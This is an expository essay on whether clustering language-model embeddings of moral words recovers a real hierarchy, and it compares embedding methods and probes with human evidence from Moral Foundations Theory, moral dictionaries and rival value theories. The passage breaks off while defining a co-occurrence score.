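# Can clustering of language model embeddings recover a real hierarchy of moral concepts?

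## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. To do this, it turns each word or passage into a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them. This list, called an embedding, gives the position of the word or passage as a point in a space, where words that people use in similar ways tend to be near each other. Researchers have begun to treat the layout of these points as evidence about moral concepts. They embed words such as "honesty" and "betrayal", or whole sentences about right and wrong, and look for groups, axes and hierarchies. It is an open question whether these hierarchies show how moral concepts are related or only which words appear together in text.

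Suppose someone embeds fifty moral words and runs a hierarchical clustering algorithm on the vectors. The algorithm returns a tree in which "kindness" is paired with "compassion", "generosity" joins them one branch up, and "cruelty" is on a separate branch with "malice". Quite different facts could produce this plausible result. People may think of kindness and compassion as closely related, or writers may simply use the two words in the same kinds of sentence. The pairing may also depend on which words are in the list. If "mercy" and "pity" were added, "compassion" might be grouped with them instead. The tree shape itself is not evidence of a real hierarchy, because the algorithm returns a tree for any fifty vectors, including random ones.

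*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of how chatbots choose in everyday dilemmas, does much the same thing on a larger scale. It embedded 2,288 value terms and grouped the vectors step by step into a hierarchy with four levels of 2,288, 175, 33 and 4 entries. Two annotators then judged the placements. Where they agreed with each other, the hierarchy matched their judgment 96.7% of the time. That is decent evidence that a reader will accept the placements, but much weaker evidence for this hierarchy over others. Readers might equally accept a hierarchy with five top categories, or with four different ones.

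### From words to angles

Embeddings build on an idea linguists proposed in the 1950s, now called the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates it with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is good with garlic and over rice, and has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess that it is a leafy green.

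The simplest embedding represents a word by how often each other word appears within, say, four words of it. Later methods learn shorter vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. Word2vec, a well-known example, moves a word's vector towards the vectors of words found near it in text and away from those of words drawn at random. The individual coordinates of these learned vectors have no clear meaning, so a word's vector is informative only through its position relative to those of other words.

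The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top line multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products; the bottom line multiplies the two lengths. In two dimensions, if "kindness" is at (4, 3) and "compassion" is at (3, 4), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If "justice" is at (−3, 4), its products with "kindness" cancel out, so the cosine is 0 and the two vectors are at a right angle. A cosine of −1 would mean opposite directions. Moving "kindness" out to (8, 6) changes neither cosine. The formula divides by length because frequent words tend to have long vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything.

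The similarity between two word vectors can depend heavily on which context words are counted. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near three target words in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". As expected, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and only 0.018 with "cherry". But if the "pie" column is deleted, the cosine between "cherry" and "information" rises to 0.90, even though the target words and the corpus are the same.

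Cosine also often fails to separate opposites, which matters for ethics because many moral distinctions are between opposites. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that one of a word's closest neighbours is often its antonym, since words like "up" and "down" share almost every aspect of meaning except direction. "Kindness" and "cruelty" are a similar pair. The problem can also affect whole sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long, nearly identical sentences about grant funding, and 0.98 after one of them was negated.

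A word also often has no single vector to compare. Word2vec gives each word one fixed embedding, whatever the sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of "bank", whose fixed vector has to combine two meanings, the place that holds money and the side of a river. Modern models compute a new vector from the surrounding words each time, so "just" has different vectors in "a just war" and "just a minute". These context-dependent vectors are activations, the numbers passing through the model's layers as it processes text, and they count as embeddings too.

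Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined three early contextual models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2) and found that one fixed vector per word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors across contexts. To get a single embedding of "kindness" from such a model, a researcher must therefore choose a layer and either one sentence containing the word or many sentences to average over, and each choice can change the embedding.

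Ethayarajh also found that the vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, in any layer. If they crowd into a narrow cone, even unrelated words have a high cosine, so a value of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for that model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) ties the reliability of cosine to the geometry of the particular model and offers a check for it. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) also cites evidence that cosine understates the similarity of very common words in context-dependent embeddings. Cosine can still be useful, but these problems affect a moral map before any clustering starts.

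### Clustering, projecting and probing

Once the vectors exist, a researcher can cluster them into groups or nested groups, or project them from hundreds of dimensions to two or three to draw a map or name an axis. Researchers often do both. A lesson from Programming Historian, a teaching site for the digital humanities, reduces the dimensions of about 9,000 documents, clusters the result into a hierarchy, and uses human expertise only to validate the groups. The resulting structure is unsupervised, meaning nobody told the algorithm which categories to look for.

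The person running the analysis decides which form of structure suits the data. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) observe in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* that many standard algorithms learn a single form, fixed in advance. K-means returns separate clusters, hierarchical clustering returns a tree, and principal component analysis returns a space with axes.

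Unlike clustering, a linear probe requires labeled examples. A researcher labels, say, 500 sentences about harm and 500 about other things, then trains a simple classifier on the model's activations for those sentences. The classifier learns a weight for each coordinate, adds up the weighted coordinates, and labels a sentence "harm" when the total passes a threshold. The weights form a vector, which gives a direction in the activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more harm-like the sentence. A probe can therefore test whether a model's activations distinguish a category the researcher has already chosen, but it can't discover that harm is a natural category, because the researcher supplied that category in the labels.

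High accuracy can mislead too. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe may score well just by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also run control tasks, in which they assign labels to words at random and check whether the probe does nearly as well. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe for parts of speech may just be recognising the word itself. A moral probe would have a similar flaw if it had learned to spot words such as "stab" and "poison".

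*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) combined these methods by training probes for six moral foundations (categories from a psychological theory, including care and loyalty) and then clustering the probe directions. The directions did not fall into the theory's two larger groups at any layer of the model. Because people supply the categories in such a study, only their arrangement comes from the model.

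### Trees, dimensions and circles

Much of the confusion about moral hierarchies comes from running together three shapes that make different claims.

A concept hierarchy, or is-a tree, orders concepts from general to specific, with each specific concept falling under a more general one. One concept falls under another if every instance of the first is also an instance of the second, as every dog is a mammal. The relation runs one way and usually carries upwards, so if dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, dogs are animals. People have built such trees by hand for moral words. ConceptNet, a public database of everyday relations between concepts, lists honesty, loyalty, courage, compassion and kindness as types of virtue, and also, mistakenly, the phrase "the only reward of virtue". The VIA classification, a psychological system of 24 character strengths, adds a layer in between, placing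 kindness under the virtue of humanity, along with love and social intelligence.

The tree from the fifty words differs from a concept hierarchy because every word in it sits at the tip of a branch. If "virtue" is on the list, it may appear next to "kindness" but never above it. The branching points have no names until a researcher supplies them. Cosine similarity alone also cannot show which of two concepts is more general, because it is the same in both directions. Reading the tree as a concept hierarchy therefore adds a claim that the algorithm cannot establish.

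Two dimensions can be correlated without one being a kind of the other. Early work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, which Jurafsky and Martin summarise in their textbook, scored words on valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). "Courageous" scores 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4, while "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Dominance rises with valence across the textbook's four sample words, but being in control is not a kind of pleasantness. Moral concerns such as care and fairness could likewise tend to rise together in people or in texts without either containing the other. A clustering algorithm given those correlations would still place care and fairness on a shared branch.

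In a circular arrangement, concepts also have opposites. Colours are a familiar example, since red shades into orange and eventually, through violet, back into red, with contrasting colours opposite each other. Schwartz's model arranges human values in a similar circle, with compatible values adjacent and conflicting ones opposite. A tree distorts this kind of arrangement. Suppose eight concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, 45 degrees apart, so that neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. Any split into two runs of four separates two pairs of neighbours and groups together concepts 135 degrees apart, whose cosine is −0.71. The tree's main branches would then depend on where the algorithm happened to cut the circle.

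Real domains may not fit any of these neatly. When Lake and colleagues let an algorithm link 33 animals freely, using 102 features, the main structure it found resembled the biological tree, but with extra links between branches. If animals need these extra links, moral concepts may well need more.

### When to call a structure real

A hierarchy of moral concepts could be "real" in several senses, and studies that seem to contradict each other are sometimes testing different ones. Three standards cover most of what researchers require.

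One is human fit, meaning that the structure matches how people relate the concepts. A researcher can ask people how similar each pair of words is, compute the cosine for the same pairs, and measure how well the two agree. The wording of the question matters because an embedding may match people's judgments of relatedness well and their judgments of similarity badly. "Coffee" and "cup" are strongly related but not similar, and "crime" and "punishment" look like a moral pair of the same type. Agreement with either kind of judgment would not establish an is-a tree, because that requires people to judge whether one concept is a kind of another.

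Another is stability, meaning that the structure survives a change of corpus, word list or method. Changing a small technical setting can be enough to break it. Jurafsky and Martin report that when word2vec used a window of two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, which are things of the same kind. When the window was widened to five words, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which come from the same story.

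An artifact is structure that comes from the corpus, the word list or the algorithm and corresponds to no relation between the concepts. Instability is a good sign of an artifact, but stable structure can also be one, since different corpora can share the same bias. *Value Entanglement* (2026) offers a possible example. It built a direction for moral goodness in a GPT embedding model by subtracting the embeddings of phrases like "morally wrong" from those of phrases like "morally upstanding", and built another for grammatical correctness in the same way. The two directions correlated at 0.58, while a control attribute, how physical a movement is, correlated with each at 0.04. Some of what looks like moral structure may therefore be general approval. That need not be an artifact if people's own ideas of good conduct and good grammar overlap as much, which would have to be checked against human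 data.

The most demanding standard is that the model uses the structure when it produces moral judgments. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes information that a system could use from information that it does use. Linear probes and similarity comparisons show only that the information is present in a convenient form. To show use, researchers remove or alter part of the activations and check whether the output changes.

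Features that help a probe detect a concept may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The study tested truth rather than morality, but a direction that detects "fairness" could also have little effect on the model's behaviour.

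Interventions also need care because, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) warns, they may push a network so far from its normal operation that what follows is incoherent. A changed answer would then show only that something broke. One changed answer is also weak evidence for a hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) treats an edit's consistency with the rest of the hierarchy as a stronger test. If researchers could move "loyalty" from the virtues to the vices inside a model, its answers about loyal friends and loyal soldiers should shift too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly says that a genuine representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks.

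A structure can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a map of values might agree closely with survey data but have no effect on the model's answers. A model could also rely heavily on a blend of moral and grammatical approval that no human would endorse.

None of the three settles which moral view is correct. A model trained on old sermons might place "obedience" next to "virtue". The congregation could agree with the placement, every algorithm could reproduce it, and removing it could change the model's verdicts, but none of this would be an argument that obedience is a virtue.

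## What human evidence says about the structure of moral concepts

To judge whether a cluster of moral words matches human thinking, researchers need to compare it with how people group moral concepts. Most take that grouping from Moral Foundations Theory, whose categories, called foundations, fall into two larger groups and so look like a hierarchy. Psychologists have tested this hierarchy since the late 2000s. The individual foundations have held up fairly well, although their number keeps changing. The two larger groups appear clearly in American data but in few of the other countries where researchers have looked for them.

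### The foundations and their two groups

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain how moralities can differ sharply between cultures and still share themes. They argued that people everywhere are predisposed to certain kinds of quick moral intuition, called foundations, and that each culture builds its own virtues and rules on them. Care concerns suffering and cruelty, fairness concerns equal treatment and cheating, loyalty concerns standing by one's group, and authority concerns respect for legitimate leaders and traditions. Sanctity, which many studies call purity, concerns bodily and spiritual contamination. Each foundation includes both a virtue and its violation, so "compassion" and "cruelty" both belong to care.

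Haidt and his collaborators then sorted the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are individualizing, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are binding, because they hold groups together. As *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts* (Landy and Bartels, 2017) points out, this split concerns what the foundations do for a society. It doesn't establish whether people also organise moral concepts in a hierarchy, with "binding" above "loyalty" and "loyalty" above "patriotism". Haidt and his collaborators mostly wrote about evolution and culture, not about how people organise concepts.

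The list of moral foundations was never meant to be final, and liberty was later proposed as a sixth foundation. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) notes that the theory's founders have always cared more about the claim that morality consists of several things than about the exact number.

### What the questionnaires measured

Jesse Graham and colleagues wrote the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as unequal treatment, is to their moral decisions. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. According to North-Hager's university news article *Mapping the Moral Domain*, the team surveyed 35,000 self-identified liberals and conservatives.

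Researchers analysed the survey answers with factor analysis, which looks for sets of items that the same people tend to rate high or low together. If respondents who want children to learn loyalty to their country also tend to say that everyone should defend it, the two items probably share a factor. Factors therefore describe how people differ from one another. Respondents do not judge whether loyalty resembles authority. If all respondents valued loyalty to the same degree, and likewise authority, the two would show no correlation, however closely they connected the ideas.

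Five factors fit the answers better than two factors (individualizing and binding) or one, but the fit was still not good. Atari's team reviewed later studies in which five factors again fit better than the alternatives, but always substantially below the usual thresholds. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found none of the existing models adequate and built a new one over five studies with 11,496 people. The new model keeps care and fairness intact, but splits sanctity in two and divides loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. It also keeps individualizing and binding as higher-level factors, and needs a general factor, which may partly reflect some people's habit of agreeing with whatever they read.

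Some of the structure in the survey answers was also an artifact of how the questions were phrased, just as a cluster can be an artifact of the word list. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and got a much better fit once their model allowed for the two item formats.

Results from other cultures conflict. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for five factors across 30 societies, using a short form of the questionnaire, although individual items related to the factors differently in Western and non-Western samples. Another team used the short form in 27 countries and concluded that scores from different countries were not comparable. Earlier work by Atari and colleagues found that the foundations were densely connected to one another in Iran, whereas American data showed two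 separate groups.

Atari, Haidt, Graham and their colleagues responded by rewriting the questionnaire. They tested 116 statements in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave the 50 best to 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each, and kept 36. The new version replaces fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). The two scores correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A tree with a single "fairness" node would hide this distinction, and so would a word list that groups "equity" with "merit".

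Six factors fit the pooled answers well, partly because the researchers dropped 14 statements that belonged to several factors at once. A few of the remaining statements still belong to more than one. The statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty has a loading (a measure of how closely answers follow a factor) of 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. The statement about treating the body as a temple has loadings of 0.21 on sanctity and 0.37 on authority.

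The evidence for the upper level was much weaker. Atari and colleagues drew a network for each nation, linking two foundations if people's scores on them still correlated after controlling for the other four, and then searched for tightly linked groups. In 262,629 Americans' answers to the old questionnaire, the foundations had split almost completely into two groups, with care and fairness in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. But in 16 of the 19 nations, all six foundations formed a single group. Ireland and New Zealand showed something like the American pattern, with care and equality separate from the rest, while in Peru the separate pair was equality and sanctity.

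This is probably the best evidence against a universal individualizing/binding split, but it has two weaknesses. About 205 people per nation is a small sample for finding groups among six correlated scores. Every statement in the new questionnaire also endorses its foundation, so a respondent who tends to answer "that describes me" gets higher scores on all six, which makes a single group more likely. Neither problem explains the result from Peru very well. Atari and colleagues conclude that relations between the foundations depend on culture, so a researcher who wants a human tree for comparison would have to specify which culture it comes from.

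### A tree from people's own inferences

Landy and Bartels's study bears more directly on moral concepts. They told participants about one misdeed and asked how likely the same person was to commit another. For example, they asked how likely someone who edges ahead of another person in a long line would be to drive past an injured man on an empty road.

The method comes from research on natural categories. People who learn that robins have some hidden biological property expect it in sparrows more than in geese, because they think robins are more closely related to sparrows. By the same logic, if people group fairness with care and separately from authority, those who learn of a fairness violation should think a care violation is more likely than an authority violation.

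The tree that Landy and Bartels found differs from the one the theory suggests. Their 372 participants judged violations of six foundations (the usual five and liberty), along with rude acts and morally neutral ones such as parasailing. The average likelihood they gave was 52% for fairness paired with care and 57% for fairness paired with authority. When Landy and Bartels clustered the averages, care, fairness, loyalty, authority and plain rudeness fell on one branch, which they tentatively named "propriety". Liberty and sanctity fell outside it. Participants agreed closely enough to suggest that they were drawing on shared beliefs, so the result is a human tree of moral concepts.

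Two further experiments compared the trees directly. Participants chose the new tree's predicted answer 61% of the time when picking between two people, and 74% of the time when picking between two misdeeds. A third experiment controlled for the possibility that people rate bizarre acts as unlikely whatever else they know about someone, by subtracting each participant's baseline estimate for the act. Learning of a misdeed on the same branch of the new tree then raised estimates by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a misdeed on a different branch. For the tree based on Moral Foundations Theory, the increases were 11.6 and 5.3 points. The new tree still predicted participants' judgments better, but both trees had some predictive value.

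Participants do not seem to have treated sanctity violations as a single kind. In every other category, two violations of the same kind seemed to go together better than violations of different kinds. Two authority violations, for example, scored 68%. Two sanctity violations scored only 36%, slightly below sanctity paired with care (37%) or authority (38%). The choice of examples may explain this, since Landy and Bartels matched the categories for wrongness but not for strangeness, and they note that sanctity violations are often highly unusual. Their working assumption was that people organise concepts in a tree, and their clustering would have produced a tree whether or not people do.

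### How researchers built the moral word lists

Embedding studies mostly use lists of words that somebody has assigned to the foundations, and rarely use questionnaire answers directly. How those lists were made therefore matters a good deal.

Graham, Haidt and a few colleagues compiled the first Moral Foundations Dictionary from thesauruses and their own discussions. *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021) counts 156 words and 168 word stems in it. A stem such as "venerat-" assigns "venerated" and "veneration" to the virtues of authority. This approach assumes that experts can tell which words express a foundation, and that a word expresses that foundation wherever it occurs.

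Jeremy Frimer and colleagues enlarged the dictionary to just over 2,000 words for version 2.0. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the experts began with typical words for each foundation, used word2vec to find their nearest neighbours, and kept or rejected each neighbour by hand. If version 2.0's loyalty words cluster together in an embedding, that is partly because of how they were selected. MoralStrength, a lexicon of about 1,000 words, has the same problem, because its developers also started from seed words and expanded them through embedding similarity (*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2024).

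The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary is based on crowdsourced annotations of news articles. Each annotator was assigned a moral foundation and highlighted the passages that expressed it. A word's care weight is the share of its appearances, in the articles care annotators read, that fell within passages they highlighted. For "suffer", that share is 0.32. Each of the 3,270 words has five such weights, one per foundation, so a word need not belong to a single foundation. This method assumes that a word takes on the moral meaning of the passages around it.

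Sample entries from Nguyen and colleagues show the differences clearly. The samples from the extended dictionary are the words with the highest weights.

| Foundation | First dictionary | Version 2.0 | Extended dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | compassion, cruel, protect, war | genocide, mother, nurse, pity | tortured, pocket, cruel, harsh |
| Fairness | bigot, equity, honesty, impartial | defraud, liar, trust, vengeance | rigged, undermining, disproportionately, compensation |
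| Loyalty | ally, deceive, enemy, patriotic | homeland, infidelity, nation, wife | disrupt, wing, dictatorship, betrayal |
| Authority | obey, protest, rebel, tradition | boss, father, police, uprising | elect, throwing, ambitions, sponsored |
| Sanctity | chaste, filthy, germ, pious | catholic, leper, organic, pandemic | raping, sexually, swamp, rigged |

"Swamp" is probably listed under sanctity because the articles date from November 2016 to January 2017, just after an American presidential campaign that promised to "drain the swamp". Version 2.0 has a different kind of bias, since it lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to score 6,800 Reddit posts about family, posts that mentioned a father scored higher on authority, and those that mentioned a mother scored higher on care.

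The lists also don't determine the shape of the hierarchy. Version 2.0 divides each foundation into virtue and vice. For authority, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives "obey" and "respect" as examples of virtue and "disobey" and "chaos" as examples of vice. A researcher can group the ten lists first by foundation, which puts "obey" near "disobey", or first by virtue and vice, which puts "obey" near "compassion". Some words also have more than one parent. "Exploit" counts towards both care and sanctity in the first dictionary, and "allegiance" appears under both authority and loyalty in version 2.0.

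The dictionaries have surprisingly few words in common. The first dictionary and version 2.0 share 281 words, which is 47.5% of the first dictionary and 13.8% of version 2.0. Of the words in the extended dictionary, 89.5% appear in neither. This low overlap would matter less if the dictionaries gave similar scores to the same texts, but they don't always. On held-out news articles, the extended dictionary's care scores correlated at 0.62 with scores from version 2.0's list of care vices, but its loyalty scores correlated at only 0.16 with scores from the list of loyalty vices.

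The dictionaries also agree only modestly with human annotators. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled with moral foundations, and tested several methods on a tenth of them. They scored each method by how often it ranks a random text that contains a foundation above a random text that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The first dictionary scored between 0.54 and 0.64 depending on the foundation, version 2.0 between 0.59 and 0.66, and the extended dictionary between 0.59 and 0.69, even though some of the test sentences came from the articles used to build the extended dictionary. A language model the researchers trained on the labels scored between 0.83 and 0.85. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) likewise describes dictionaries as less precise than language models.

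The lowest scores, 0.51 to 0.59, came from a method that many embedding studies rely on. It averages the vectors of a few seed words for each foundation, such as "loyal", "solidarity" and "traitor", averages the vectors of the words in a text, and takes the cosine between the two averages. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same word vectors scored 0.71 to 0.77, so the vectors contained information about the foundations that the seed-word averages captured poorly.

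Version 2.0 has done better on an easier test. Provalis Research, a software vendor, reports on its page *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0* that the dictionary's developers asked more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write short essays, each on one virtue or vice. The essays contained more words from the list matching their topic than from the other lists, and the difference was clearer than with earlier dictionaries. This test is easier because people asked to write about loyalty use loyalty words, while loyalty is much harder to detect in a tweet whose author had something else in mind.

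Human labels are themselves an uncertain standard, because annotators disagree and the final labels depend on how their answers are combined. Two of three annotators labelled one tweet about a "race war" as harm, while the third labelled it as care and fairness. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if a single annotator marked it. *Beyond Human Judgment* criticises strict majority voting for discarding the more ambiguous cases, and models the disagreement statistically instead.

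### Rival maps of morality

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray reject separate foundations. They argue that people judge acts against one template, in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and that an act seems more immoral the better it fits. On this view, disobedience and impurity seem wrong because people perceive a victim, whether or not an outsider would. In one of Gray's experiments, people who had to answer quickly were more likely to see victims in acts designed to be harmless. Gray has also objected that the usual sanctity examples are weirder than those for other foundations, which fits Landy and Bartels's odd results. Critics reply that if harm covers whatever people perceive as harmful, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. If Schein and Gray are right, the main structure in moral concepts is a scale of perceived harm, and any branches are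 secondary.

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation uses game theory to derive seven kinds of moral behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for passages that judged these behaviours, and the judgment was positive in 961 of 962 cases. This is good evidence that people widely approve of all seven, but not that they sort morality into these seven categories. A questionnaire based on the theory provides some support for the categories, since a seven-factor model fits the answers. The questionnaire separates family from group, much as Zakharin and Bates separated clan from country.

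Curry has also proposed that the seven combine like chemical elements. Filial piety, for example, combines duty to family with deference to superiors. A strict tree can't place it under both, because each concept in such a tree has only one parent category.

*The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) presents a lexicon for this theory, built on the same annotation platform as the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. Neither lexicon can show which set of categories is better, because crowd annotators find the categories they are given, whether those are the seven kinds of cooperation or the five moral foundations.

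Shalom Schwartz's value circle has unusually broad cross-national support. Respondents rate how important items such as "honest" or "social power" are as guiding principles in their lives, and Schwartz maps the items so that those whose ratings correlate more highly lie closer together. The items group into ten values, which fall in roughly the same order around the circle in samples from more than 60 countries. The order is universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, tradition and conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism. A stricter test by Schwartz and Klaus Boehnke, with 10,857 people in 27 countries, supported the circular order, but a version with uneven gaps between the values fitted the data better.

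Values opposite each other on the circle have the lowest correlations, but these need not be negative, since people who rate one value highly often rate most of them highly. The circle also includes values that few people would call moral, such as excitement and pleasure. It still conflicts with Moral Foundations Theory where the two overlap. Schwartz's survey counts "loyal" as part of benevolence, alongside "honest" and "helpful", whereas Moral Foundations Theory groups loyalty with authority and sanctity. This is probably because Schwartz's item is about being faithful to one's friends and group, while many loyalty items in the other questionnaires are about one's country. A word2vec embedding has only one vector for "loyal", so it has to average the two meanings.

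### Graded membership, thin terms and thick terms

All these maps disagree about which categories exist. Research on concepts suggests the categories may also lack sharp borders. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They see robins as more typical birds than penguins, for instance. Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, holds that people judge membership by resemblance to typical cases rather than by a checklist of features. James Hampton later found that such judgments can violate the logic of an is-a tree. People agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but many deny that car seats are furniture.

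Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found a similar pattern for the moral word "lie". They described a typical lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, then wrote stories in which some of these three elements were missing. People rated statements with all three elements as clearly lies and statements with only some of them as lies to intermediate degrees. The speaker's belief affected the ratings most. Landy and Bartels expect "propriety" to be similar. They doubt that it has necessary and sufficient conditions, and describe its members as sharing a family resemblance.

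However, graded ratings do not prove graded membership. Sharon Armstrong and colleagues found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than most other odd numbers, though everyone knows that a number is either odd or not. *Representations of moral violations* argues that people may agree widely on the features of moral violations while differing predictably on which acts count as violations. Two people could agree that moral violations are wrong everywhere and deserve punishment, but disagree about whether eating pork is one. A tree of acts would show their disagreement without showing that they share a concept of moral violation.

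Philosophers distinguish thin terms such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without saying much else, from thick terms such as "cruel" and "courageous", which both evaluate and describe. Some would accept a tree with "bad" at the top and "cruel" beneath it, because they analyse "cruel" as "bad" plus a description, much as a definition of "dog" adds features to "mammal". Others, following John McDowell and Bernard Williams, reject this analysis because they deny that anyone can state the descriptive part without already relying on the evaluation. A simpler objection to the tree is that some positive terms do not strictly fall under "good". Brutal honesty, for example, is honest but may not be good.

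Experiments suggest that positive and negative thick terms differ. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter asked people whether a speaker contradicts herself if she uses a thick term about someone and then denies making any evaluation. People saw more of a contradiction with negative terms like "cruel" than with positive ones. In a study of large text corpora with Lucien Baumgartner, they also found that the modifiers "truly" and "really" help to separate thick adjectives like "courageous" and thin ones like "awful" from descriptive adjectives like "narrow" and words with merely pleasant associations, like "sunny". Ordinary text therefore contains evidence of which words are evaluative, but this evidence doesn't place thick terms under thin ones in a hierarchy.

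The foundation-based resources mostly leave out thin terms. Nguyen and colleagues excluded the first dictionary's "morality general" category. Annotators of the Reddit comments had a "thin morality" label for moral concern without a clear foundation, but the same researchers recoded those comments as containing no foundation. A comment that says only "this is wrong" is plainly moral, but it doesn't fit any branch of a hierarchy built on foundations.

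### What a fair benchmark can be

The human evidence does not support a single tree that every embedding should reproduce. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the probing study described earlier, found no individualizing/binding split in a language model. This is evidence that the model's structure differs from the one in the American questionnaire data, but it could still be human-like, because most of the national samples in Atari's study also lacked the split. For the same reason, a model that did show the split might only have learned a pattern common in American English text.

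A fair benchmark would begin with people's judgments of the same words or acts given to the model, in the same language. The questions people answer must fit the claim being tested. People's inferences about misdeeds, like those Landy and Bartels collected, can test whether a model associates the same violations with each other that people do. Testing an is-a hierarchy requires questions such as "Is every act of betrayal also an act of disloyalty?", asked in both directions. Ratings of what people value can test a map of values, but they provide little evidence about which concepts are similar.

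The benchmark also needs a measure of how well people agree with one another. If similarity ratings from two random halves of the participants correlate at 0.7, an embedding that reaches 0.65 is doing about as well as can be expected, while one that reaches 0.3 is falling short. Each population needs its own figure because averaging across countries would hide differences like the one between Peru and Ireland. The word list should not come from an embedding, which rules out version 2.0 unless the researcher returns to the original expert words. The list should also include thin terms and words with several parents, even though they make the result less tidy.

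Finally, the benchmark should compare how well a tree, a circle, a single scale and overlapping groups fit the human data, testing each shape on judgments that were not used to fit it. Otherwise the benchmark would assume the structure it is meant to test. A few predictions about particular concepts could be tested without settling the overall shape. For example, loyalty to country and respect for authority are in the same group in the American networks, in all 19 of Atari's national samples and in Landy and Bartels's tree. An embedding that separated them would conflict with all of these sources, provided that its examples of loyalty were about countries and not friends.

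## What word co-occurrence alone predicts

Even if an embedding reproduced a tree that people agree on, it would be unclear where the tree came from. The simplest explanation is that related words appear near each other in text, and the embedding reflects how often they do. Counts of word pairs are enough to produce a tree-like arrangement in which broad branches separate before fine ones. But the same counts, and so the same arrangement, can come from related concepts or merely from the mix of texts in the corpus.

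### From counts to vectors

To compare co-occurrence with chance, let P(i) be the probability that a randomly chosen word in the corpus is word i, and P(i, j) the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is i and j. If writers scattered words at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i) × P(j). The ratio

R = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

is therefore 1 at chance level. If "kindness" and "compassion" each account for one word in 10,000, chance predicts the pair once in 100 million. If it actually occurs three times in 100 million, R is 3. The logarithm of R is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which here is 1.10.

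Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use a closely related score:

M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

M is 0 at chance level and 1 when R is 3. If two words never co-occur, M is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity. The two scores rank word pairs in the same order and are almost equal near chance level (for R = 1.1, both are about 0.095). The values of M for all pairs of words form a symmetric table called the normalised co-occurrence matrix.

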